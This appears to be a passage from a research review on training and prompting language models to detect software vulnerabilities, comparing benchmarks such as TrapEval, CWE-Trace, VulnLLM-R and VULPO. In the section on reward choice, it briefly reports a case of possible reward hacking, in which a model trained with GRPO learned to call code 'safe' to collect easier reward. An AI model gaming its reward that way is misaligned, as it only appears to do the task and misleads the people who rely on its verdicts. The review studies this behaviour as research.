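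Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models do better when a patch changes more of the text. They measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, a score that combines matches in text, syntax and the flow of data between variables. The rank correlation between similarity and performance was between −0.033 and −0.074 for the five models. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation in ranks. The correlation was statistically significant for all five models, which is possible for such a weak relationship because there were over 3,000 test functions.

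The differences between groups of pairs are larger than one would expect from that correlation. Among pairs whose two versions had a similarity above 0.95, Qwen3-8B flagged 46.98% of the vulnerable functions and 39.41% of the patched ones, a gap of 7.6 points. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.80, the gap was 28.2 points. The other four models followed the same pattern. In most test pairs the two versions were very similar, and a single right-or-wrong verdict is a noisy measure, so a sizeable difference among the less similar pairs barely affects the correlation.

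It is hard to say whether doing better on large patches is a fault. A model that reacts to the amount of changed text would do so, but so would a careful human reader, because a large patch gives more evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only a weak bias that fits their idea of a trap.

### Adding explanations to the labels

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a second version of each model on written explanations of the labels. An advanced language model, such as GPT-5.4, wrote each explanation from the code, the correct label, the bug class, its official description and the developer's commit message. The fine-tuned models then had to write similar explanations from the code alone before giving their verdicts.

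This made the models steadier. The harmless edits mostly changed their F1 by at most 1.12 points, and performance no longer correlated detectably with textual similarity. After training on unrelated code, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 64.60% of patched functions instead of 94.38%.

But it also flagged far fewer of the vulnerable ones, 69.41% instead of 96.98%. Its gap rose only from 2.6 to 4.8 points, so most of the improvement in false alarms came from flagging less code overall. When Llama was trained and tested on pairs, explanations reduced the gap from 10.0 to 5.9 points, and on unrelated code from 61.3 to 37.1. DeepSeek-LLM-7B's recall on pairs fell sharply, from 73.45% to 46.31%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that can't complete an argument for a flaw tends to label the code safe. They also warn that the lost recall may have hidden a remaining dependence on textual similarity.

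The comparison with an untrained model is more favourable. Qwen3-8B can write out its reasoning without fine-tuning, so Huang and colleagues tested it before and after training on explanations. Its gap rose from 7.2 to 34.5 points on unrelated code, but only from 3.4 to 6.4 on pairs. Training clearly helped the model with new functions, but taught it very little about the difference that a patch makes.

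Another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, then compared the failed explanations with the reference ones and sorted the errors into eight types. False alarms often came from misreading which code would run or what a library function does. For Qwen2.5-Coder in one setting, these errors accounted for 32.0% and 17.7% of false alarms, but only 6.1% and 5.2% of missed flaws. Missed flaws more often involved misunderstanding the bug class or concurrent code. Qwen3.5-plus was the only judge, and it classified the text of the explanations, which may not reflect how the tested model reached its verdict.

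Huang and colleagues doubt that larger models would avoid this problem, and they cite Weissberg and colleagues' study of code metrics in support. But the larger fine-tuned models in that study were about the same size as those Huang and colleagues used, so neither study tests the claim on much larger models.

### Kernel bugs from a later year

A reasonable objection to TrapEval is that a single function may not contain the cause of the flaw. Zibaeirad and Vieira reduce this problem in CWE-Trace, their benchmark of 834 Linux kernel samples (417 vulnerable-patched pairs). When a fix involves several functions or files, the sample includes them and the relevant definitions. Two reviewers checked the samples and removed changes unrelated to security.

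The benchmark has 628 samples of bugs from 2024 or earlier and 206 of bugs from 2025. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models without fine-tuning and 15 fine-tuned variants. The variants were Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned with LoRA separately on each of five older datasets. The models could abstain, but abstentions counted as errors.

Most untrained models were right about half the time, and the best, CodeLlama, reached 52.1%. To show what lies behind such averages, Zibaeirad and Vieira use a measure of bias that they call the Directional Failure Index:

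DFI = (share of vulnerable samples judged vulnerable) − (share of patched samples judged safe)

The score is positive for a model that tends to answer "vulnerable" and negative for one that tends to answer "safe". On the older bugs, the untrained DeepSeek-R1 scored +94.8 points and GPT-4.1-mini scored −85.5. Both were right about 50% of the time, because DeepSeek-R1 labelled almost everything vulnerable and GPT-4.1-mini labelled almost everything safe.

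The versions of Llama 3.1 8B show how fine-tuning changed this bias:

| Training data | DFI, older bugs | DFI, 2025 bugs | Accuracy, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −41.4 | −53.4 | 50.6% |
| VDISC | +86.3 | +95.6 | 49.7% |
| PrimeVul | −92.4 | −94.7 | 48.6% |
| MegaVul | −53.2 | −60.7 | 47.4% |
| LineVul | −88.1 | −87.4 | 44.9% |
| Devign | −3.7 | −1.5 | 1.3% |

Zibaeirad and Vieira call this "calibration without comprehension", meaning that training changes the threshold at which a model labels code vulnerable without making it better at telling the two versions of the code apart. The table supports this, but it gives less support to their further claim that a model's original bias dominates fine-tuning, because the choice of dataset could push Llama almost all the way to either extreme. Each model version's bias did stay stable from the older bugs to the 2025 ones. The version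 in the Devign row has almost no bias because it gave a verdict on only 4.1% of the older samples, so DFI needs a second figure beside it.

Abstention also explains the most impressive gain. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B gave a verdict on 36.9% of the older samples, and its average accuracy over both periods was 11.9%. After fine-tuning on LineVul's data, it gave a verdict on 96.3% of the older samples, and its average accuracy rose by nearly 40 points to 50.4%, about the same as random guessing.

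The DeepSeek-R1 results are hard to use because the listed model without fine-tuning has 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one has 32 billion. On the older bugs, all five fine-tuned versions tended to answer "safe", while the model without fine-tuning strongly tended to answer "vulnerable". Fine-tuning, size or both could explain the difference. They could also explain DeepSeek-R1's reported gains of 9.2 to 25.9 points in assigning older samples to the right broad family of weaknesses.

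### Covered classes, named classes and seen bugs

Zibaeirad and Vieira found that fine-tuning helped no more with bug classes in the training labels than with other classes. If it had taught the models about particular classes, it should have helped most with the labelled ones. On the 2025 bugs, Qwen3-4B improved almost equally on covered and uncovered classes, while Llama and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both. Qwen3-4B's result is what one would expect if its gain came mainly from abstaining less. Coverage can matter under other training, though. *VulnLLM-R*, whose main model learns to reason, reports that a version trained without reasoning scored 37.6% lower on held-out classes in Python and 12.9% lower in C.

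Naming the class in the prompt barely helped either. Among the untrained models, the hint raised accuracy by 4.5 points at best and lowered it for four of the eight. It often changed many verdicts without making them more accurate overall. On the older bugs, Mistral flagged 88.2% of vulnerable samples without the hint and 20.1% with it, while the share of patched samples it cleared rose from 10.5% to 73.9%. Its accuracy fell from about 49% to 47%.

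Fine-tuning on VDISC helped some models name the class of a flaw, but only for the five classes its labels cover. On older samples from those classes, it raised the share of exact answers by 33.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1, and by 26.7 for Llama. On other classes, the same models did no better or slightly worse. This fits the idea that they learned a few labels instead of a general way to diagnose flaws. But the five classes had only 15 samples, so the gains amount to five more correct answers each for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1, and four more for Llama.

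The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how well models name bug classes in general. Its abstract puts exact accuracy below 1.3%, but its results section gives 14.71% for GPT-4.1-mini on the 2025 bugs. The second figure comes with a per-model comparison and is probably right for that set. The paper's counts, pooled over 23 models, imply that about 35 of the 103 vulnerable samples from 2025 are use-after-free bugs, so even 14.71% is poor compared with the roughly one-third accuracy of a program that always answers "use-after-free".

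Zibaeirad and Vieira also looked for contamination. Nearly 60% of the older CVEs appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets, but no model did consistently better on those than on the rest. After training on LineVul's data, Qwen3-4B improved by 33.2 points on the CVEs in its training data and by 36.0 on the others. Models that had not been fine-tuned did no worse, on average, on the 2025 bugs than on the older ones.

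Their explanation is that a shared CVE number does not mean shared code. A dataset may list several functions under one CVE, and the function with the flaw may be missing from the training set. This was true of all eight overlapping CVEs they checked in LineVul's data. They estimate that 84% of 281 overlapping samples contained nothing useful to memorise, but their counts don't support that figure. They list 88 samples with the wrong class and 49 from LineVul's data, which is at most 137, or 49%. The measured result doesn't depend on this estimate, but it is limited because memorisation is hard to detect in models that do no better than chance.

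Zibaeirad and Vieira also report that, in a balanced check on data from the training domain, performance stayed near chance on both the training and validation portions. If the models never learned to classify their own training examples, their failure on the 2025 bugs may reflect ineffective training more than an inability to generalise from it.

### A dataset's own test and an independent one

Most researchers test a fine-tuned model on held-out examples from the same dataset they used to train it. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) checked how well such scores predict performance on other data. They built BenchVul, a benchmark with 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 fixed versions for each of the 25 types of weakness that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. They kept only flaws that a reader can recognise from the function alone. Where they lacked real examples,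 they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write artificial ones and GPT-4o check them.

They also built TitanVul, a training set of 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes. They merged seven public datasets, removed duplicates and had language models check whether each change repaired a vulnerability. They then trained six small models (up to 3 billion parameters) on each dataset. UniXcoder was usually among the best. The next table gives UniXcoder's accuracy and the share of valid vulnerability fixes that earlier studies found in each dataset.

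| Training data | Valid fixes | Own test | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25.0% | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36.0% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| DiverseVul | 60.0% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86.0% | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |
| CleanVul | 90.6% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| SafeCoder | not given | 71.3% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
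| TitanVul | not given | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

BenchVul has as many fixed functions as vulnerable ones, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model trained on BigVul had the best score on its own dataset's test but the worst on BenchVul, where it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and about 87% of the fixed ones.

However, the table shows accuracy on new data falling for only three datasets and rising slightly for the other five. A model should not score higher on new data than on held-out data from its training source unless the new data is easier. BenchVul is probably easier than most of the other datasets because its flaws were strictly selected to be self-contained, so the drops for BigVul and CVEfixes may understate the problem.

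BenchVul is also less independent of TitanVul than described, because its real examples come from the same seven datasets and were filtered by language models in a similar way. Li, Bui and colleagues removed functions that occurred in both, but when they searched for duplicates within the datasets, they matched only functions that were identical apart from spacing. If they used the same method to compare BenchVul with TitanVul, lightly edited copies could have remained. *JavaVulBench* offers stricter splits of about 30,600 Java methods, including one in which the training and test code come from different projects and one that withholds a whole family of weaknesses from training.

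Li, Bui and colleagues added 100 artificial examples per class to TitanVul, and UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. The same process had generated part of BenchVul, so the model might simply have learned its style. The revised conference version, *Out of Distribution Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2026), scores real and artificial cases separately. Training on TitanVul alone gave 88.1% on real cases and 78.5% on artificial ones. Adding the artificial examples raised accuracy on real cases to 93.2%, so learning their style can't explain the whole improvement.

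These are by far the best results for fine-tuning on vulnerable and fixed code in any of the three studies. They are hard to reconcile with the 59.0% that the revised version reports for the same training set's own test. The difference may come from clearer examples or leftover near-copies, and the published figures don't separate the two. Success also varied by bug class in the 2025 results. UniXcoder reached 93% on SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query, but only 58% on use-after-free. A fix for SQL injection often has a recognisable form, while spotting a use-after-free usually requires following the order of events.

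### How much do wrong labels explain?

Li, Bui and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to bad labels. Datasets usually get their labels from commits that fix a vulnerability, but these commits may also tidy up or extend unrelated code. Automatically labelling every function in such a commit marks harmless ones as vulnerable. In BigVul, 94% of the supposed pairs that remained after the first round of cleaning had identical code before and after the patch, so a model couldn't learn from them what a patch does.

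As evidence for this explanation, the paper reports that accuracy on BenchVul rises steadily with the share of valid fixes in the training data. Adding more data without the same care helped less. UniXcoder reached 64.7% when trained on all the public datasets combined, compared with 76.7% when trained on TitanVul alone.

With only six datasets, however, other differences between them could produce the same pattern. For instance, CleanVul contains many web vulnerabilities and BigVul mostly memory errors, while BenchVul covers both. The pattern also holds less well on the C and C++ cases alone, where CleanVul, with 90.6% valid fixes, falls behind DiverseVul, with 60.0%.

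Wrong labels also distort the tests. *VulValidate* (2026) corrected the labels in BigVul and DiverseVul and retested five detectors. Without retraining, the precision of one of them, LineVul, fell from 90.7% to 46.7% on BigVul. Its ability to rank vulnerable functions above safe ones hardly changed, so the old labels had mainly made its final classifications look more accurate than they were. Retraining on corrected labels improved F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. The corrections also changed which functions remained in the test, which accounts for part of these differences.

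Wrong labels have the opposite effect on TrapEval, where they make a detector look worse. If a "patch" fixed nothing, a perfect detector would give both versions the same verdict, and the test would count one as an error. Huang and colleagues say that more than half of the labels in each dataset they merged are accurate. Even if only half of their pairs were genuine, a perfect detector would flag the vulnerable versions about 50 percentage points more often than the patched ones. After training on such pairs, their models showed a gap of 5 to 11 points without explanations and 3 to 7 with them.

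## Does training a model to reason help with unseen bug classes?

Reasoning training teaches a model to write an analysis of the code before giving a verdict, and trains it on both. This may help with unseen bug classes because the steps of a good analysis could apply to more classes than surface features do. The most direct evidence comes from *VulnLLM-R*, whose seven-billion-parameter model scored about as well on bug classes missing from its training as on the full test sets. A version trained to answer without reasoning did much worse on those classes.

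### How the training works

Training usually begins with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the written reasoning of larger "teacher" models. VulnLLM-R's student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its teachers were the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The researchers had each teacher analyse every piece of code eight times. They discarded analyses with wrong answers (rejection sampling) and kept the shortest of the correct ones.

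Most of the code was left without a usable analysis, because both teachers often failed on every attempt. The researchers therefore studied typical errors and wrote 73 short rules, covering 19 bug classes, to guide the teachers through another round. With the rules, the teachers produced about 30% more training examples. The student was not given the rules, because a user would not supply them. DeepSeek-R1 then summarised the analyses, and the student trained first on the full versions and then on the summaries.

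Imitation has a weakness that Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, point out. The student sees only good answers, so it gets no practice in telling a sound analysis from a flawed one, which is a problem when a small patch is all that separates vulnerable code from safe code. Reinforcement learning can supply this practice. The model writes several analyses of the same code, a scoring rule gives each one a reward r, and training makes the better ones more likely. All the reinforcement learning described here uses a method called GRPO or a variant of it, which compares each analysis with the others in its group:

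advantage = r − mean r of the group

Some versions also divide by the standard deviation. Training makes analyses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The choice of reward can affect whether further training helps. VulnLLM-R tried reinforcement learning (GRPO) after distillation, giving the highest reward for a correct verdict that also named the right CWE. The model got worse because it increasingly called code safe. The paper suggests this may be reward hacking, where a model collects reward without doing the intended task: "safe" is easier to get right because it doesn't require a CWE. VulnLLM-R dropped this step, so its results on held-out classes come from distillation alone.

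### Results on held-out classes

The Python test covered 24 CWEs, six of which were absent from training. The C and C++ test covered 45 CWEs, 14 of which were absent from training. The F1 scores below measure how well a model identifies the correct CWE.

| Training | Python, all | Python, held-out | C, all | C, held-out | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered and summarised reasoning (VulnLLM-R) | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
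| Unfiltered reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |
| Answers only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

The answers-only version scored best on both full sets, despite drops of 37.6% in Python and 12.9% in C on held-out classes. Those sets include the held-out classes, so its lead on its training classes must be even larger. Reasoning training therefore made the model worse on familiar classes and better on unfamiliar ones, as expected if the answers-only version relied more on features specific to its training classes.

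Training on written reasoning was not enough by itself. After training on unfiltered analyses, the model's F1 on held-out classes in C was 0.359, about half that of the version trained only on answers. Wrong analyses in the training data are one likely cause. Their length is probably another, since the researchers say that summarising them reduced how often the model ran out of space or kept repeating itself.

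*VulnLLM-R* does not name the held-out classes, so readers can't tell how close they are to the trained ones in the CWE hierarchy. The training classes include out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes, which share the parent CWE-119. If a held-out class were another kind of buffer error, the model would have little new to learn, whereas a missing permission check would be a much harder test. A model trained on use-after-free would likewise have little new to learn about double free, and the researchers treated those two as interchangeable when grading their whole-project results.

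The Python result also rests on few examples. The test set has 71 vulnerable samples, and only about 18 would belong to held-out classes if the samples were spread evenly across classes. The C and C++ set is larger, with 507 vulnerable samples, but the paper reports two different F1 scores for VulnLLM-R on C and C++ without explaining why. One is 0.737, and the other, in a table on model sizes, is 0.601. That difference of 0.136 is larger than the model's lead of 0.093 over the answers-only version on held-out classes in C.

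The Java score measures transfer to a new programming language, and the paper doesn't say that any of the 25 bug classes in the Java test were new. Every Java sample comes from the Juliet suite of artificial programs, and Juliet's C and C++ programs were in the training data, so the model had already been trained on programs of the same style. Qwen had also almost certainly been trained on plenty of Java before fine-tuning.

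### Did the model learn why the code is dangerous?

A model could do well on held-out classes because of what it learned before the reasoning training. The researchers argue that their base model's poor performance rules this out. But their table of held-out results doesn't compare the model before and after training. It has no row for the original Qwen model, and the row labelled "base" is the version trained on unfiltered reasoning.

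The answers-only version is a partial control. It started from the same Qwen model with the same knowledge, so the gap between the two versions must come from their training. However, training to reason may have helped the model use what it already knew, which would be a real benefit but is different from working out a new bug class from examples of others. A model that writes an analysis can recall a textbook description of a bug class along the way, while one that answers immediately has less chance to do so.

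The teachers' analyses may also have mentioned held-out classes. In a sample analysis in the paper, the model checks for null pointers, buffer overflows and use-after-free before judging the code safe. If the teachers did the same, an analysis of some other bug could have exposed the student to a held-out class. The researchers removed code that overlapped between training and test data, but they don't describe checking the analyses for mentions of held-out classes.

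The scoring may also exaggerate the answers-only version's failure. That version learned to output a CWE number directly, and none of its training answers contained a held-out number. It could detect a flaw and still lose credit by naming a familiar class. A yes-or-no score on the held-out classes would show how much of the gap comes from naming, but the paper's table does not include one. *VulReaD* (2026) describes similar naming errors in detectors that write explanations. When the true class is rare, these detectors tend to name a common or closely related CWE instead. One correctly flagged a piece of code but labelled the flaw CWE-763 (release of an invalid pointer) instead of CWE-401 (failure to release memory).

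The held-out C classes were probably easier for VulnLLM-R than the full set, since it scored higher on them. Ease alone can't explain the gap between versions, because the answers-only version scored lower on the same classes. But it does mean that the score of 0.776 is not evidence that leaving those classes out of training had no effect on the model's performance. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train a second model with those classes included and test both models on them.

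These function-level tests are also narrow. The researchers removed PrimeVul samples that lacked enough context to judge, which makes the labels fairer but favours self-contained flaws. They also built an agent that retrieves other functions as needed, and tested it on five modified real projects. The agent's additional training covered the categories of 24 of the 25 known bugs in those projects, so the test measured generalisation to new projects more than to new bug classes.

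The agent found fewer bugs than commercial models mainly in the web server Nginx, where it sometimes missed interactions between distant functions. This was typical of use-after-free cases. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got some of these cases right without seeing the relevant code. The researchers suspect that both models already knew how Nginx works.

### Rewarding the analysis

*VULPO* made reinforcement learning work by rewarding the analysis as well as the verdict. Its student, Qwen3-4B, reads a C or C++ function together with related functions up to two calls away, type definitions and global variables. It first learns from filtered analyses by DeepSeek-R1. It then writes eight analyses of each sample, which a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares with the CVE description, the developer's commit message and the patch. The reward is

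R = 0.4 + 0.2L + 0.4C if the verdict is right
R = −0.4 if the verdict is wrong

L measures whether the analysis points to the relevant code, and C measures whether it explains the cause. Each can be 0, 0.5 or 1. A verdict on vulnerable code is correct if it identifies the particular flaw that the patch fixed, and a verdict on patched code is correct if it doesn't report that flaw. An answer in the wrong format loses another 0.2.

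Suppose the model writes four analyses of a vulnerable function. Two miss the flaw and get −0.4 each, one names the flaw but explains nothing correctly and gets 0.4, and one is entirely correct and gets 1.0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.15 gives advantages of −0.55, −0.55, 0.25 and 0.85. Training therefore reinforces the full explanation more than three times as strongly as the bare verdict, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would reinforce both equally.

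VULPO also gives extra weight to vulnerable code and to samples that the model rarely gets right, to make it less likely to answer "safe" by default. In a preliminary experiment, rewarding only a correct verdict made the model perform worse than it did with distillation alone. Rewarding the right CWE led the model to call everything safe, and VulnLLM-R reports a similar result.

The main test used the newest tenth of the dataset. The table below shows the results on vulnerable-patched pairs, and its last column is Cichoń and Dmitruk's net score (correct minus reversed).

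| Model | Correct | Flaw reported in both | Flaw reported in neither | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.45% | 1.18% | 87.61% | 3.76% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, distillation only | 14.95% | 2.39% | 79.70% | 2.97% | 12.0 |
| VULPO-4B | 22.60% | 5.38% | 65.77% | 6.24% | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.50% | 3.59% | 71.95% | 1.95% | 20.6 |
| VulnLLM-R-7B | 5.08% | 1.75% | 89.61% | 3.57% | 1.5 |

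The training improved Qwen3-4B, and most of the gain in net score came from distillation. VULPO-4B matched the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 on correct pairs but reversed more pairs. A second judge model that was not used in training gave almost the same pairwise accuracy, 22.32%, so VULPO-4B had not simply learned to exploit the first judge's scoring.

VulnLLM-R did worse than the untrained Qwen3-4B, despite its good F1 on held-out classes in its own test. The comparison favours VULPO-4B, which trained on older samples from the same dataset and in the same format. Even so, VulnLLM-R's result suggests that it can handle new classes in real code only to a limited extent, at least when a model must identify the specific flaw and recognise its fix.

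### New vulnerabilities and new projects

VULPO tested models on 31 pairs from CVEs newer than any of the models' training data. VULPO-4B did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 and was competitive with DeepSeek-V3.1. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its performance because the CVEs were so recent, but each pair accounts for 3.2 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The new vulnerabilities could also belong to bug classes that appeared in the training data.

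The same limit applies to VULPO's results by bug type, because the researchers split their main dataset by date and withheld no class. All the models had relatively high recall on unchecked buffer copies (CWE-120) and integer overflows (CWE-190), which often have a recognisable form. VULPO-4B had the highest recall on use-after-free, double free and race conditions (bugs that depend on the timing of concurrent operations). Detecting these three types usually requires following events across several functions, so the researchers see this result as evidence of reasoning beyond surface patterns.

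That may be right, but recall also rises when a model reports more flaws. The table above implies that VULPO-4B found 28.0% of the flaws overall and wrongly reported 11.6% of the repaired ones, compared with 26.1% and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1. VULPO-4B's recall was therefore about two points higher, and its false-alarm rate about six points higher. Recall by class cannot show whether its lead on use-after-free came with a similar increase in false alarms.

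Every model did poorly on improper access control (CWE-284). These flaws are often missing checks, as on the invoice website, so a model has to infer what the program should forbid. If reasoning training had taught models a general habit of identifying the conditions code relies on, it should have helped here.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, tested a similar approach on new projects. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, can query a code property graph, a map of which functions call each other and how data moves between them. It must support its verdict by citing numbered points in the graph. The reward is

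R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × class

The evidence score measures how closely the cited points match those chosen by a teacher, Claude Opus 4.7. It can be calculated exactly with little compute, but it gives less credit to a model that finds a different valid argument. The class score gives half credit for a CWE one step away from the right one in the hierarchy.

Rewarding evidence helped much more than rewarding the verdict or the class. With a reward for the verdict alone, the model judged 27.7% of PrimeVul pairs correctly, up slightly from 26.4% after distillation. Adding the class score raised this to 28.9%, and adding the evidence score raised it to 37.8%. The model rewarded only for its verdict tended to call both versions vulnerable, whereas VulnLLM-R's researchers saw a bias towards "safe". The full system also beat Claude Opus 4.7 itself, which judged 27.3% of pairs correctly.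 However, Opus saw only the function and could not query the graph.

On 648 functions from 217 projects outside the PrimeVul data, the model got 9.3% of pairs right before training, 24.8% after distillation and 30.2% after reinforcement learning. Recall fell from 47.2% to 42.3% with distillation, then rose to 57.7% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did make the model better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, but most of the extra recall came from flagging more code. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the rise reflects better detection and not just a lower threshold for flagging code, because precision stayed at about 57%. But on a balanced test, constant precision means that the false positive rate rises in proportion to recall. Their figures imply that it went from about 32% to 44%, so the gap between it and recall grew only from 11 to 14 points.

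Both 2026 results are stronger evidence about generalisation to new code than to new bug classes, because *Graph Is the Verifier* splits its data by project and the revised *VULPO* splits by date. *JavaVulBench* has a split that withholds a whole family of weaknesses, so it can be used to test reasoning models on classes further from their training.

### Why written reasoning lowered recall elsewhere

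These gains seem to conflict with the TrapEval study, in which adding written explanations to ordinary fine-tuning made models miss more flaws. One difference is that TrapEval's teacher model was given the right answers before it wrote its explanations, an approach that Li, Yu and Wang call rationalisation. These explanations can include facts that can't be inferred from the code, and a student model trained on them may learn to invent such facts. With rejection sampling, the teacher has to find the flaw without being given the answer, so its successful analyses are more likely to be based on the code.

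Li, Yu and Wang found that rejection sampling worked better than rationalisation for distillation. The VULPO researchers, three of whom also worked on that study, tried to reproduce an earlier method from *Boosting Vulnerability Detection of LLMs via Curriculum Preference Optimization* (2025), which reports accuracy gains of 12% to 23% on two older datasets. On VULPO's test, their reproduction got 4.63% of pairs right, compared with 7.45% for the untrained model. They attribute the low score to teacher models that were given the answers and to poor filtering of the analyses. However, the released code was too incomplete for an exact reproduction, and the method differs from VULPO's in other ways too.

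Reinforcement learning can also correct a tendency to answer "safe" that remains after distillation. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' test on new projects, recall dipped after distillation and recovered after reinforcement learning. Distillation still seems necessary as a first step. When they skipped it, their model never queried the graph, so reinforcement learning had no successful investigations to reward. Too much distillation can hurt, though. VULPO found that one to three passes through the distillation data worked best, probably because a model that imitates its teacher too closely stops trying other lines of analysis.

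The conflict between TrapEval and VulnLLM-R may also be smaller than it looks. TrapEval did not hold out any bug classes, so the fairest comparison is with VulnLLM-R's full test sets, where most of the classes were familiar. On those sets, the model trained to reason also scored lower than the one trained on answers alone, by 0.074 in Python and 0.047 in C.

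## Do examples in the prompt help a model find new instances?

Putting labelled examples in the prompt takes far fewer resources than training, and anyone who can query a model can do it. The examples often change a model's verdicts substantially, but in the published comparisons, much of the improvement also appears when researchers pick the examples at random. Well-chosen examples help most clearly in Python. On pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ code, models still perform close to random guessing.

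### How an example can change a verdict

An example can show the model what the task is. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that models did almost as well on a range of classification tasks with randomly labelled examples as with correctly labelled ones. The examples must have helped mainly by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning, in which the model learns a new rule linking inputs to labels.

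An example can also make a model more likely to answer "vulnerable", whatever the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* shows such a shift without examples. When only the text around the code changed, models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

Or the example can show the model the mistake itself. A model that has just seen the use-after-free snippet might check whether the new code also uses memory after freeing it. Only this use of the example would count as generalising from a known instance to a new one.

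As with fine-tuning, higher recall may only mean that the model flags code more readily, so the gap between the shares of vulnerable and safe code it flags matters more. Examples could widen that gap just by making the task clearer. Showing that the model learned the mistake would require examples of the same mistake to work better than random ones. Giving the examples random labels would be another useful check, but none of the detection studies described below did so.

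### Random, same-class and similar examples

*Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2025) has the comparison that best separates these effects. Ouchebara and Dupont put six labelled functions, three vulnerable and three safe, in the prompt before each test function and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the test function was vulnerable. In one version, they chose all six examples at random. In another, the three vulnerable examples had the same CWE as the test function.

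The last version used retrieval to choose six training functions for the prompt. A small code model, CodeBERT, turned every function into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the prompt included the six whose embeddings were closest to the test function's. The table gives the share of functions that Llama flagged in each version.

| Examples | BigVul: vulnerable | BigVul: safe | Gap | PrimeVul: vulnerable | PrimeVul: safe | Gap |
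|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 84% | −20 | 91% | 89% | 2 |
| Random | 28% | 10% | 18 | 44% | 16% | 28 |
| Same class | 27% | 10% | 17 | 44% | 14% | 30 |
| Most similar | 67% | 27% | 40 | 64% | 30% | 34 |

Ouchebara and Dupont conclude that random examples mainly removed the model's bias towards answering "vulnerable". This clearly explains part of the effect, since Llama flagged far less of both the vulnerable and the safe code. But the examples probably also clarified the task, because the gap between the two flagging rates widened by 38 points on BigVul and 26 on PrimeVul.

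Examples from the same class did no better than random ones, which counts against the idea that Llama learned the mistake from them. It doesn't rule the idea out, because three examples of use-after-free might all resemble the four-line snippet while the test case resembles the kernel bug. The paper also doesn't explain how safe test functions were matched to a class.

Similar examples produced the widest gap on both datasets, but they beat random ones by 22 points on BigVul and only 6 on PrimeVul. Near copies could account for this difference. PrimeVul's split keeps functions from the same commit together, while Ouchebara and Dupont made their own split of BigVul and don't mention any such precaution.

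Fine-tuning the model with an added output layer that returned a probability worked better than any prompt. This version was 94.9% accurate on BigVul and 74.0% on PrimeVul, compared with 70.0% and 67.0% when the prompt included similar examples. But a version fine-tuned to write its answer as text reached only 57.3% on PrimeVul, below the 64.0% for a prompt with six random examples.

The researchers also briefly trained the model on the six similar functions before each verdict, instead of putting them in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 78.0% on BigVul and 69.0% on PrimeVul. They suspect that prompting only helps a model draw on what it already knows, whereas training can add knowledge. All these figures come from a single split of each dataset, without confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise.

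### Learning from mistakes or from neighbours

Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested two ways of choosing 20 examples. Learn-from-Mistakes asks the model about each program in a labelled training set and draws the examples from those it gets wrong. Learn-from-Nearest-Neighbors chooses the programs most similar to the test program, measured by the angle between their embeddings a and b:

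similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

*The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, continues this work by also reporting the variation between runs and studying which parts of the prompt influence the answer. Both works use GPT-5-mini and two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The prompt allows only a yes or no answer, so the open models cannot write out an analysis first. The table gives accuracy for two of the models.

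| Test set | GPT-5-mini: none | Random | Similar | Qwen: none | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, Python | 76.3% | 78.9% | 89.5% | 70.5% | 61.6% | 79.2% |
| NodeMedic, JavaScript | 75.7% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 37.5% | 63.2% | 71.3% |
| PrimeVul, C/C++ | 53.5% | 56.0% | 55.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| SVEN, C/C++ | 53.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| DiverseVul, C/C++ | 59.3% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 49.7% | 59.9% | 65.9% |

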